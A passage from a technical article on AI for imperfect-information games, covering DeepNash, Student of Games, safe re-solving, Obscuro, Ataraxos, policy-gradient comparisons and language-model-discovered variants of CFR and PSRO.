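| Master of the Flag | 30 | 100% |
| Demon of Ignorance | 800 | 97.1% |
| Asmodeus | 800 | 99.7% |
| Celsius | 800 | 98.2% |
| Celsius1.1 | 800 | 97.9% |
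| PeternLewis | 800 | 99.9% |
| Vixen | 800 | 100% |

These results show that DeepNash was far ahead of earlier programs, but they are weak evidence of how it compares with strong human players. Sokota and colleagues, who later built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, won at least 97 of 100 games against each of the last five programs in the table and consider those programs useful only as a sanity check. DeepNash's perfect scores against Probe and Master of the Flag come from 30 games each, so its true win rate against either could be as low as about 90%.

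In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) on Gravon, an online games platform. This placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings when *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* appeared. Its announcement describes DeepNash's opponents as top expert human players.

Sokota and colleagues dispute this description and say the opponents were far below the top human level. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit again in the next game. An expert who knew this might have done better.

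This is a serious objection to using the Gravon result as evidence that DeepNash is hard to exploit. A policy with a serious weakness could still win 84% of its games if no opponent found it, whereas an equilibrium policy would hold up even against opponents who studied it for weeks. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison, since they present their own program as the first to surpass the best human Stratego players, but the small number of ranked players is easy to check.

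DeepNash's later demonstration games against attendees at the 2023 Stratego World Championship give a better idea of how it compared with the best players. It won 19 and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. This suggests that DeepNash was below their level. The losses don't prove that its policy was far from equilibrium, because even a player with an equilibrium policy sometimes attacks the wrong piece, and the policy's guarantee applies only to the average result.

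More testing of DeepNash is unlikely. When Sokota and colleagues asked to play Ataraxos against it, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. OpenSpiel has also removed the public R-NaD code. For large games, Timbers and colleagues proposed training a best response to the agent being tested. This could have put a lower bound on DeepNash's exploitability, but it would require a working copy.

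### Bluffing

The games DeepMind published show DeepNash doing things people associate with good Stratego. In one, it used a Scout, which has rank 2, to chase the opponent's 8. The opponent didn't know the Scout's rank and apparently took it for the 10, so they tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy, the only movable piece that can capture a 10 without being lost itself. DeepNash eliminated the Spy while risking only a Scout.

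DeepNash learned to bluff without being programmed to, for the same reason players bluff in Kuhn poker. If a player chased an 8 only with a 9 or a 10, the opponent could safely treat every unknown chaser as a strong piece and run away. The player could then chase with Scouts too, at little risk. But if most chasers were Scouts, the opponent would attack them. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the same network, learning from the same games, so it can learn to exploit either extreme.

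This explains why an equilibrium includes some bluffing, but it doesn't show whether DeepNash bluffs at the right rate. Unlike in Kuhn poker, nobody has worked out the correct rate for chasing with a Scout, which would depend on the positions of the other pieces and everything the players have revealed.

The same logic applies to setting up the board. DeepNash usually puts the Flag on the back row and surrounds it with Bombs, but occasionally leaves it without them. If it always used Bombs, an opponent who found a group of them would know where to send the Miners.

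### Trading pieces for information

In another published game, DeepNash lost a 7 and an 8 early on, while its human opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or higher. In exchange, it had identified the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s, and had kept its own most important pieces secret. The network estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and DeepNash won.

DeepNash also hides the identities of its own pieces. In one position, its 9 could have captured a 6, but the policy gave that move no probability. The paper suggests that keeping the 9 hidden was worth more than capturing the 6.

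Apart from the R-NaD penalty, DeepNash's reward depended only on the outcome of the game, not on capturing pieces or discovering their ranks. The network's value estimate depends on what the player knows, so a position in which the player has located the enemy 10 can have a higher value than one with more pieces and less information. Once the opponent's 10 and 9 are visible, for example, the player's 8 can attack unknown pieces without risk of losing to either. Over many games, such advantages make training more likely to reinforce the moves that led to them.

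The 70% estimate comes from self-play, so it reflects DeepNash's chances against an opponent who plays like DeepNash, not necessarily against the person it was playing. DeepMind also chose which games to publish. A better test would take many positions in which one side has made the same trade of pieces for information and compare how often each side goes on to win.

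## How does Student of Games search when information is hidden?

DeepNash chooses almost every move by running its network once. The best chess and Go programs also search, so they can use extra computation on the current position. Student of Games is a single algorithm that searches both in games where players see everything and in games with hidden information. Schmid and colleagues published the final version of their paper on it in *Science Advances* in November 2023.

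### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

AlphaZero tries out sequences of moves, estimates the value of the positions they lead to, and uses those estimates to choose the most promising first move. This only makes sense if each position has a definite value regardless of how the players reached it, which isn't the case when information is hidden.

In Kuhn poker, the first player may hold the 2 and face a bet. Calling is then worth the same as folding if the second player bluffs with the 1 a third of the time, and more than folding if the second player always bluffs with it. The first player sees the same card and betting in both cases, but the value of calling depends on how often the second player would bluff with the 1, even if the second player holds a different card.

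The searching player's own policy matters too. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win counts double if either player chooses scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%, and every action is worth zero on average. A program that looks one move ahead using these equilibrium values therefore has no basis for choosing the 40–40–20 mixture over always playing rock, which an opponent could beat every time with paper.

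A common workaround is to guess the hidden cards at random, simulate play from there, and repeat with new guesses. Schmid and colleagues tested a search of this kind on Leduc poker. Its exploitability was still 0.465 chips per hand with the best settings they found and 10,000 simulations per decision, while a standard policy-gradient learner reached 0.078 without search.

### Public belief states

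Student of Games adds the missing probabilities to the position. The result, called a public belief state, consists of everything both players have observed, plus a probability for each private situation each player could be in.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game run by a referee. Two players each have one of 52 cards, but only the referee can look at them. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee checks the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards. This game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, but neither player has private information. A position is now the betting so far plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a move is a list of 156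 probabilities, three for each card.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, so a search can stop at one and use an estimate of that value. In Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands, so a public belief state contains 2,652 probabilities, along with the shared cards and the bets.

A real opponent doesn't reveal their policy, so the program has to use the one its own search computed for them, which may be wrong.

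### The network and the growing tree

Student of Games has a neural network that takes a public belief state as input. The network predicts a counterfactual value, which CFR uses to calculate regrets, for every private situation of both players. In hold'em, that means 2,652 values at once. CFR computes a strategy for each hand separately, so it requires a value for each one rather than a single average. The network also suggests a policy for the player to move, with separate action probabilities for each private situation.

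The search itself, growing-tree CFR, starts with a small tree and alternates between two steps:

1. **Regret update.** The program runs CFR on the current tree. It passes the players' beliefs down to the leaves, uses the network to estimate the values there, and passes these values back up to update the regrets.
2. **Expansion.** The program draws a possible hidden situation from the current beliefs and plays forward until it leaves the tree, then adds the position it has reached. Half of the time it chooses actions from CFR's average policy. The other half, it uses AlphaZero's rule, which favours actions that look good or that the search has rarely tried.

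In chess and Go, the program adds one move at a time to its search tree because a single good move is enough, while in poker and Scotland Yard it adds all the available actions because an equilibrium may mix several of them. The ratio of regret updates to expansions also differs. For poker, Schmid and colleagues used ten expansions per search, with 100 regret updates for each. For Go, they used up to 16,000 expansions, with one regret update for every ten expansions.

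### Searching again during play

On its next turn, the program searches again from the new position. This is risky if the opponent hasn't been playing as the program assumed.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with a variant of matching pennies. Player A secretly chooses heads or tails, then player B guesses. A pays B 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time, and B wins 2/3 on average. Suppose B assumes that A has followed this policy and searches for the best guess. Either guess wins B 2/3 on average, so the search could return "always heads". B would then win nothing if A always chose tails.

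Safe re-solving prevents this by letting the opponent choose, at the start of the search and in each private situation, whether to play on or to stop and take the payoff expected under the previous solution. In the example, A loses 2/3 by stopping, whether it has heads or tails. If B always guesses heads, A stops when it has heads, but plays on when it has tails and loses nothing. B's best policy in the modified game is again to choose heads two thirds of the time. In general, an exact solution never gives the opponent more than before in any private situation, so the new policy is no more exploitable than the old one.

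DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, could take the stopping payoffs directly from its previous search because all bets are visible. In Scotland Yard, the game may reach a position that wasn't in the previous search tree. Student of Games then goes back to the nearest earlier position in that tree and adds the path from there to the current position.

### Training on positions inside the search

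The program trains by playing against itself and searches at every decision. The policies from these searches become training targets for the network's policy output. Targets for its value output can come from game results or from further searches.

During a search, Student of Games evaluates many positions that never occur in the game. It saves some of them, and a separate process solves each with a new search and trains the network on the result. The new search also evaluates new positions, and the program saves some of those too. The network therefore learns about positions that good players would avoid but that the search still has to evaluate. DeepStack instead trained on randomly generated poker situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random.

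It is unclear how much this part of the training helps outside poker and Scotland Yard. The settings listed for Go switch it off. In a separate Go tournament, a version with it rated 1,067 Elo points above Pachi, an older Go program, while a version without it rated 1,101 points above Pachi.

### What the theorem guarantees

Schmid and colleagues proved that the exploitability of the whole procedure, including repeated searches, is at most

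$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

*D* is the number of times the program re-solves during a game, *T* is the number of rounds in each search, and ε is the network's error. *F* is the number of leaves where the search relies on the network, and *N* is the number of information sets inside the tree. *U* is the largest difference in value between any two policies, and *A* is the largest number of actions. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games if the search never removes positions from its tree.

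More rounds shrink the second term but not the first, so the network's errors limit the guarantee. A bigger tree can make the bound worse because it has more leaves. In practice, more search lowered exploitability in both games where Schmid and colleagues could measure it, Leduc poker and Scotland Yard on a very small map. Nobody has proved that the network's error is small in a full-sized game. The training procedure would converge to the right values if it could store every answer exactly, but that could take an exponential amount of memory.

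The guarantee also does not hold with three or more players. In a two-player game, whatever the opponent gains is the program's loss, but with three players, one opponent can also gain at the other's expense. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) measured the most that any one player could gain by deviating. Re-solving with the usual stop-or-play-on choice increased this gain by more than a small tolerance in 29% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc poker.

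One proposed safeguard is to calculate, after each search, an upper bound on the damage the new policy could do, and to keep the old policy if that bound is too high. In tests, this blocked every harmful update, but it accepted only 41% of the updates in Kuhn poker, compared with 86% in Leduc poker.

### Results in four games

In Scotland Yard, detectives have 24 rounds to catch Mr X, who moves in secret around a map of London with 199 stations. They see what kind of transport he takes for each move, but see where he is only on certain rounds.

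| Game | Opponent | Student of Games' result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second of search | 38 Elo points ahead |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds of search | 110 points behind |
| Chess | AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 172 points behind |
| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 1,101 points ahead |
| Go | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 1,169 points behind |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Slumbot | won 0.007 big blinds per hand |
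| Scotland Yard | PimBot, 10 million simulations | won 55% of games |

In chess, a 172-point rating deficit corresponds to a score of about 27% against AlphaZero. The gap in Go is far larger. AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move had a higher rating than Student of Games with 16,000, and Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000 simulations. Schmid and colleagues still estimate that Student of Games plays Go at the level of a top amateur, possibly a professional. They suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. Each regret update traverses the entire tree, so the running time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

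Student of Games beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by a small margin. Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL, which also searches over public belief states, had beaten Slumbot by 0.045 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Supremus, a specialised poker program, had beaten Slumbot by 0.176. The margin of error for Student of Games is 0.003, which the paper describes both as a 95% confidence interval and as one standard error. If it is one standard error, the lead is only just statistically significant.

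Student of Games also won 0.434 big blinds per hand against a program that looks for weaknesses using only folds and calls. This is a useful check because an earlier version of Slumbot lost heavily to the same program, but an opponent that could also raise might have found more weaknesses.

In Scotland Yard, Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 games against PimBot, the best existing program. That is a clear win, but it doesn't show much about how Student of Games would do against good human players, because the evidence for PimBot's strength was 34 wins in 50 games against the Nintendo DS version of the game.

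### Too many possibilities

The network needs an input and an output for every private situation consistent with the public information. That is manageable in hold'em or Scotland Yard, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, too many for the program to list. Schmid and colleagues suggest training a model to generate likely hidden situations and searching only a sample.

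*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) presents a different method, which learns a simplified model of the game that is small enough to search. In small games, its policies were less exploitable than policies trained at the same time with R-NaD, DeepNash's learning rule.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that plays the game at a superhuman level.

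A player can usually narrow the board down to at most a million positions, which fit in a computer's memory. A public belief state needs many more, because it has to include every position the opponent might consider possible, every position the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions that look completely different but are connected by nine such steps. The full set can contain 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em.

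Obscuro considers only the first steps of this chain. It lists all the positions that fit its own observations and samples a few hundred. It also keeps positions from its previous search that the opponent might consider possible if one of Obscuro's own candidates were the true position. Some of the positions it keeps contradict its own observations, but they still matter for bluffing because the opponent can't rule them out. An earlier program left its policy in those positions unchanged. Obscuro recalculates it, and scored 58% over 1,000 games against a version that didn't.

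Obscuro's search is a variant of growing-tree CFR in which only one player at a time explores unlikely moves. It evaluates the leaves with the chess engine Stockfish, rather than a network trained for the purpose, as if both players could see the whole board. Each position therefore gets a single value regardless of what the players know, which is the same problem as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Searching deeper before using these values probably reduces the resulting error.

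Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best previous program and won 97 of 100 against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com's Fog of War leaderboard 16–4. That player had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. The program ran on consumer hardware.

Cutting the chain is risky because an ignored position can occasionally matter. Zhang and Sandholm cite a counterexample in which searching this way makes a policy worse, so Obscuro has no worst-case guarantee. Obscuro also departs from the equilibrium it computes by never randomising among more than three moves, and it often plays just the most likely one. This restriction is one of its most effective features, and with it Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version that randomised more freely.

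### Learning during play

Obscuro still has to list every position that fits its own observations, which would be impossible in Stratego. Kubicek and colleagues avoid the list by taking a policy network trained by R-NaD and training it further during the game. At each decision, their program makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it for a few seconds on games simulated from the current situation.

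A second network generates the plausible hidden positions from which those games start. It builds each one action at a time, as a sequence of moves that could have led to what the player has seen. The program keeps training this network during play, because the likely hidden positions change as the policy changes. A third, very small network decides whether the opponent stops or plays on, as in safe re-solving. After the game, the program discards its changes to the policy. In early experiments, keeping them made it play worse in other situations.

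The guarantee of safe re-solving holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which is unlikely in a few seconds. Kubicek and colleagues therefore also tested a simpler version that assumes the opponent has followed the original policy and relies on regularisation to limit the changes. If the reference policies have a NashConv of ε, they proved that re-solving an entire game with a fixed reference gives policies with a NashConv of at most

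$$\varepsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}},$$

where *R* is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. With *R* = 1, ε = 0.01 and their setting of η = 0.2, the bound is about 0.46, so it would allow a nearly perfect policy to become much worse. Searching only part of a game could make the increase larger still.

In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship, training during play made weak policies much less exploitable. But it made the strongest policies in Goofspiel and Leduc poker slightly worse, probably because of noise and too little training time.

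In larger versions of Battleship, where exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, the method won more than 80% of games against networks that didn't use it and instead spent the same amount of extra training time practising from the start of the game. With or without safe re-solving, the method also improved on the original policy by more than the single-step update that Sokota and colleagues use in Ataraxos. The version without safe re-solving often did better, but these opponents weren't trying to exploit its assumptions about their earlier moves.

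## Have newer methods overtaken these algorithms?

In 2025 a program called Ataraxos beat the most decorated Stratego player in the world by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. Training it cost about 1/500 as much as training DeepNash. It doesn't use a population of policies or build a game tree. It learns by policy gradients, which cycle in their plain form, so it adds two restraints that stop the cycling. In a large comparison on five smaller games, policy gradients with such restraints also did at least as well as PSRO and R-NaD. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind has used language models to rewrite parts of CFR and PSRO, which improved both.

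### How policy gradients can avoid cycles

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning it does better than the policy's average in that situation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common version, limits the size of each change. For example, if the limit is 10% and an action has a probability of 20%, the training objective stops rewarding increases beyond 22%. PPO usually also includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out.

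Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, combines both restraints in one formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the average payoff. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often an even mixture of all the actions. The third is a penalty for moving away from the current policy, so *s* acts as a step size.

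Matching pennies shows why α and *s* have to fit together. If both players use MMD with an even mixture as the magnet, each update near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+s^2}}{1+\alpha s}.$$

Without the magnet, α is zero and this factor is always above 1, so the players spiral outwards however small their steps are. With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.995 when *s* = 0.1, so they spiral inwards, but it rises to 1.065 when *s* = 0.5, and they spiral outwards. For small α, the step size has to stay below about 2α for the players to spiral inwards.

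In most games, a strong magnet holds the policies away from the true equilibrium. The program therefore has to weaken the magnet over time and take smaller steps as it does so.

PPO's entropy bonus and its limit on policy changes roughly correspond to the two penalties. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had looked weak in earlier studies mainly because of poor settings. Popular libraries set the entropy bonus between 0 and 0.01 by default, but values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results in the researchers' experiments.

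### The comparison on five games

Rudolph and colleagues tested MMD, PPO and a variant of PPO called phasic policy gradient. They compared these algorithms with PSRO, R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play and ESCHER, a neural-network version of CFR. One of the five games was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four were standard and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in the standard versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

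These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. OpenSpiel ran out of memory calculating best responses for them, even with 256 gigabytes. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that represents each game about 1,000 times more compactly and calculated the best responses in 11 to 47 seconds on the same machine.

For each game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings per algorithm, with three runs each. They then ran each of the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds, to avoid rewarding lucky initial runs. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

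The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the specialised methods outperformed them. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close to them or matched them in a few cases, while ESCHER was far behind in every game and PSRO usually was. The table shows some of the exploitability figures, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The first PSRO column gives the figure that a tenth of the PSRO settings matched or beat, and the second gives the figure that half of them matched or beat.

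| Game | Value to first player | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | – |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 | – |

The two MMD figures are approximate and may be too low, but the gap is too large for this error alone to explain.

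It is unclear how far the result generalises, because four of the five games are closely related and one of them, Dark Hex, is an odd test of hidden information. The first player in Dark Hex has a deterministic policy that always wins, so doesn't need to randomise. This may be why PSRO, which adds deterministic policies, sometimes found an equilibrium there but did badly in the other board games.

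The default settings may also have favoured policy gradients. Their default entropy bonus came from the 2023 MMD paper, which used two of the same five games, while the defaults for neural fictitious self-play came mostly from an example for Leduc poker.

The short runs are a bigger concern. R-NaD's default settings replace the reference policy every 50,000 updates, and each update uses a new batch of at least 256 steps. With these settings, a run of 10 million steps would end before the first replacement and never get past the algorithm's first round. The search did, however, include settings with more frequent replacement. PSRO needs many steps to train each best response. When Rudolph and colleagues let it train each one for up to 20 times as long, its results got worse, probably because it had time for fewer rounds. In their preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after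 10 million steps.

They also tested only the original PSRO, not any of the later versions such as anytime PSRO. They say their results support a hypothesis but don't prove it.

The comparison is not evidence against CFR with an ordinary table of regrets. On the four board games, a faster variant called discounted CFR reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in 512 rounds. When a game fits in memory, discounted CFR is far more accurate than any of the neural networks.

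### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Ataraxos applies the same approach to a game whose strategy is far too large to store in a table. One network arranges the 40 pieces and another chooses the moves. The penalties and updates start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues compare this regularisation to an energy reserve. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then became too predictable for it to learn much more and was often easy to exploit. Weakening it too slowly held back the program's playing strength.

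| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy for moves | a recent version of its own network, replaced periodically | a fixed policy that picks a movable piece at random, then a random move for it |
| Penalty | part of the game's payoffs, with the opponent receiving what the player loses | applied to each move separately, and weakened over time |
| Policy update | neural replicator dynamics | policy gradient with limits on the size of each update |
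| Search | on fewer than 1.5% of turns | on every move after setup |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

Both programs therefore use regularisation to damp the cycles and play their final policy instead of averaging over all past policies as CFR does. Ataraxos drops R-NaD's repeated rounds, transformed payoffs and special update rule.

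The table doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed, because Ataraxos also has a newer type of network and a much faster simulator. Ataraxos trains only on moves with large estimated advantages, positive or negative, which made each training iteration about 2.5 times faster and improved learning per game. The faster simulator can explain part of the lower cost, but not why Ataraxos needed about 1/30 as many games.

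### A search with a single update

Ataraxos searches without building a tree or listing every possible arrangement of the pieces. Before each move, it does the following:

1. A belief network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It does this many times to produce a sample of plausible positions.
2. For each possible move, the program plays on from these positions, with the move network playing both sides. It stops after 40 moves and averages the network's estimates of who will win.
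3. It makes one MMD update to its policy for the current position, using those averages, and draws a move from the result.

The update can be large. Suppose two moves start out equally likely and the magnet gives them equal probability. If one move's estimated value from the search is 0.05 higher, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, that move becomes about ten times as likely as the other at the settings Ataraxos used.

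| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random when guessing pieces | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

The full search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and raised the rating by 123 points, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. Without the penalty, the program played much worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the program then exploits quirks in its own network that other opponents don't share. They also expect the benefit of extra computing time to level off, because the search imitates only one step of training.

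### Results against people

Ataraxos's main test was a 20-game series, played over three weeks, against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had beaten DeepNash. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received a fixed fee of $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

This is much better evidence than DeepNash's results on Gravon. But Stratego is such a large game that one person has few chances to find lasting weaknesses in Ataraxos over 20 games, and a program trained specifically to beat it might find more. Most of the code is public, so other researchers can try to train one, which is no longer possible for DeepNash.

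Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, the networks without search won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The closest series was against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, who lost 26–21 with 3 draws. He then lost 31–14 with 5 draws to the version with search.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Ataraxos set records for teams of two to five players, averaging between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25. All the players on a team were Ataraxos, so these scores don't show how well it would play with unfamiliar partners, which the laser-tag agents in the original PSRO paper had trouble doing. Ataraxos also beat the best previous program at the third game, *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against another.

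### Self-play without a population in Generals.io

*Generals.io* is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area around their territory, and try to capture the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play it using PPO with an entropy bonus. The agent played only against its current self and learned only from wins and losses. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

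In two months on the public ladder for one-on-one games, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. The ladder had 14,616 active players in that period, so the ranking means much more than DeepNash's third place on a site with very few active players. But speed may explain part of the agent's success, because each turn lasts only half a second.

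Straka and colleagues simplified the algorithm further than Sokota and colleagues had by dropping MMD's penalty for moving away from the current policy. They relied on PPO's clipping instead, and training remained stable. They also tried three pairs of schedules for reducing the step size and the entropy bonus. All three pairs worked about equally well, which suggests that the exact schedule matters less than Sokota and colleagues thought, but they ran each pair only once.

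Averaging the network's weights did help. The deployed network's weights were a moving average over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. After the early part of training, this network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. Ataraxos's developers also found that averaging weights gave similar or better results, which varied less between runs. This takes much less computation than averaging policies as CFR does, but it lacks CFR's proof of convergence.

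These results show that superhuman play doesn't require a population in at least some large games. They leave open whether the agents are hard to exploit, because both games are too large to compute exploitability exactly.

### Letting a language model rewrite CFR

The researchers who built these agents simplified the learning method by hand. Li and colleagues automated the search for better algorithms in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary system that also produced poker programs for *Code-Space Response Oracles*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again wrote the code.

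For CFR, the language model could change how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a policy, and averages the policies. The search started from CFR+, a faster variant that never lets total regrets fall below zero. Each candidate's score was its exploitability on four small games.

The resulting algorithm, volatility-adaptive discounted CFR, had lower exploitability than all the existing methods in the comparison on 15 of 18 games and was in the top three on the rest. The 18 games included the four training games.

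Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time to see which parts mattered. The table shows the factor by which exploitability changed, so a value of 2 means it doubled. The figures are averages on a logarithmic scale, excluding the most extreme games.

| Part removed | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |
| Extra weight on new positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
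| Predicting the next round's regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Forgetting negative regrets faster than positive ones | 16,000 | 12 |
| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | 180,000 | 101 |

Adjusting to fluctuations, which gave the algorithm its name, cut exploitability by a factor of seven on the training games but hardly helped on new ones. The language model had largely fitted that part to the training games, which were used for scoring. The last three parts in the table also helped more on the training games, but they still made a large difference on new ones.

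Keeping only those three parts gives a simpler algorithm, warm-started optimistic predictive CFR (WOP-CFR). It updates the total regret *R* for an action with the new regret *r* by

$$R^t=d_t\,R^{t-1}+r^t,\qquad d_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} & \text{if } R^{t-1}\ge 0,\\[2ex]\dfrac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value, while a negative one keeps only 39%. An action that used to be bad can therefore recover within a few rounds, whereas ordinary CFR would first have to cancel out the whole negative total.

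The next policy gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\max\!\Big(0,\;d_t R^t+\frac{r^t}{1+t/100}\Big)^{1.5},$$

where *d*ₜ now depends on the sign of the updated total. The latest regret counts a second time here, as a guess that the next round will be similar. The average ignores the first 500 rounds and then weights round *t* by *t*².

WOP-CFR had about 24% lower exploitability than the original discovery on new games, but was about six times worse on the training games. The 500-round delay before averaging may also be partly fitted to the test, because every run lasted 1,000 rounds. A run stopped after 400 rounds would have no average policy.

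### Rewriting PSRO

For PSRO, the language model rewrote the meta-solver, which could use one set of weights to choose training opponents and another to decide the final mixture of policies. The resulting algorithm, smoothed hybrid optimistic regret PSRO, combines a form of regret matching with a preference for whichever policy currently has the highest payoff.

Regret matching accounted for nearly all of the method's performance. Removing it raised exploitability on new games about 18-fold, whereas removing the preference for the top earner lowered exploitability on those games by about 5%.

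Another test addresses the objection that a new meta-solver may only weight the existing policies better without adding better ones. Li and colleagues kept the final weighting and changed only how the algorithm chose training opponents. Exploitability on new games rose about 3.5-fold, so the original way of choosing opponents had improved the population of policies itself.

The simplified version is projection matching PSRO (PM-PSRO). At each step of the meta-solver, it calculates how much each policy earns against the opponents' current mixture and subtracts the unweighted average over the population. It then applies regret matching to the running totals of these differences. If three policies earn 3, 1 and −1, the differences are 2, 0 and −2, whichever policy the player is using. The totals always add up to zero, so with only two policies at most one can be positive, and PM-PSRO reduces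 to fictitious play within the meta-game.

PM-PSRO's exploitability on new games was about 13% lower than the more complicated version's. Compared with existing meta-solvers, both versions ranked in the top three on all 18 games and best on 12.

These experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so they don't address the resources needed to train neural networks or the errors that training introduces. All the games had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and many of the test games were larger versions of training games. The published algorithms come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and neither simplified version has a proof of convergence.

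### Search procedures for any game

In September 2026 Li and colleagues extended the approach to programs that look ahead during play, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a general search procedure in C++ and separate code for each game that suggested moves, evaluated positions and guessed hidden information. The system compared the search procedure with AlphaZero's selection rule, using the same game-specific code for both, so that the procedure would not get credit for good game-specific code.

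| Games | Share in which the new procedure ranked above AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|
| 50 training games | 65% |
| 19 other existing games | 62% |
| 360 automatically generated games | 70% |
| 17 games with trained neural networks | 53% |

These averages are from five independent evolutionary runs, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. The improvement carried over to new games but mostly disappeared when neural networks supplied the advice. The 53% result in that case is too close to 50% to show a difference.

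Specialised programs were still much stronger, winning nearly every game at medium and high difficulty. Even against their easiest settings, the new programs scored only 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in nine-by-nine Go and at most 7% in chess.

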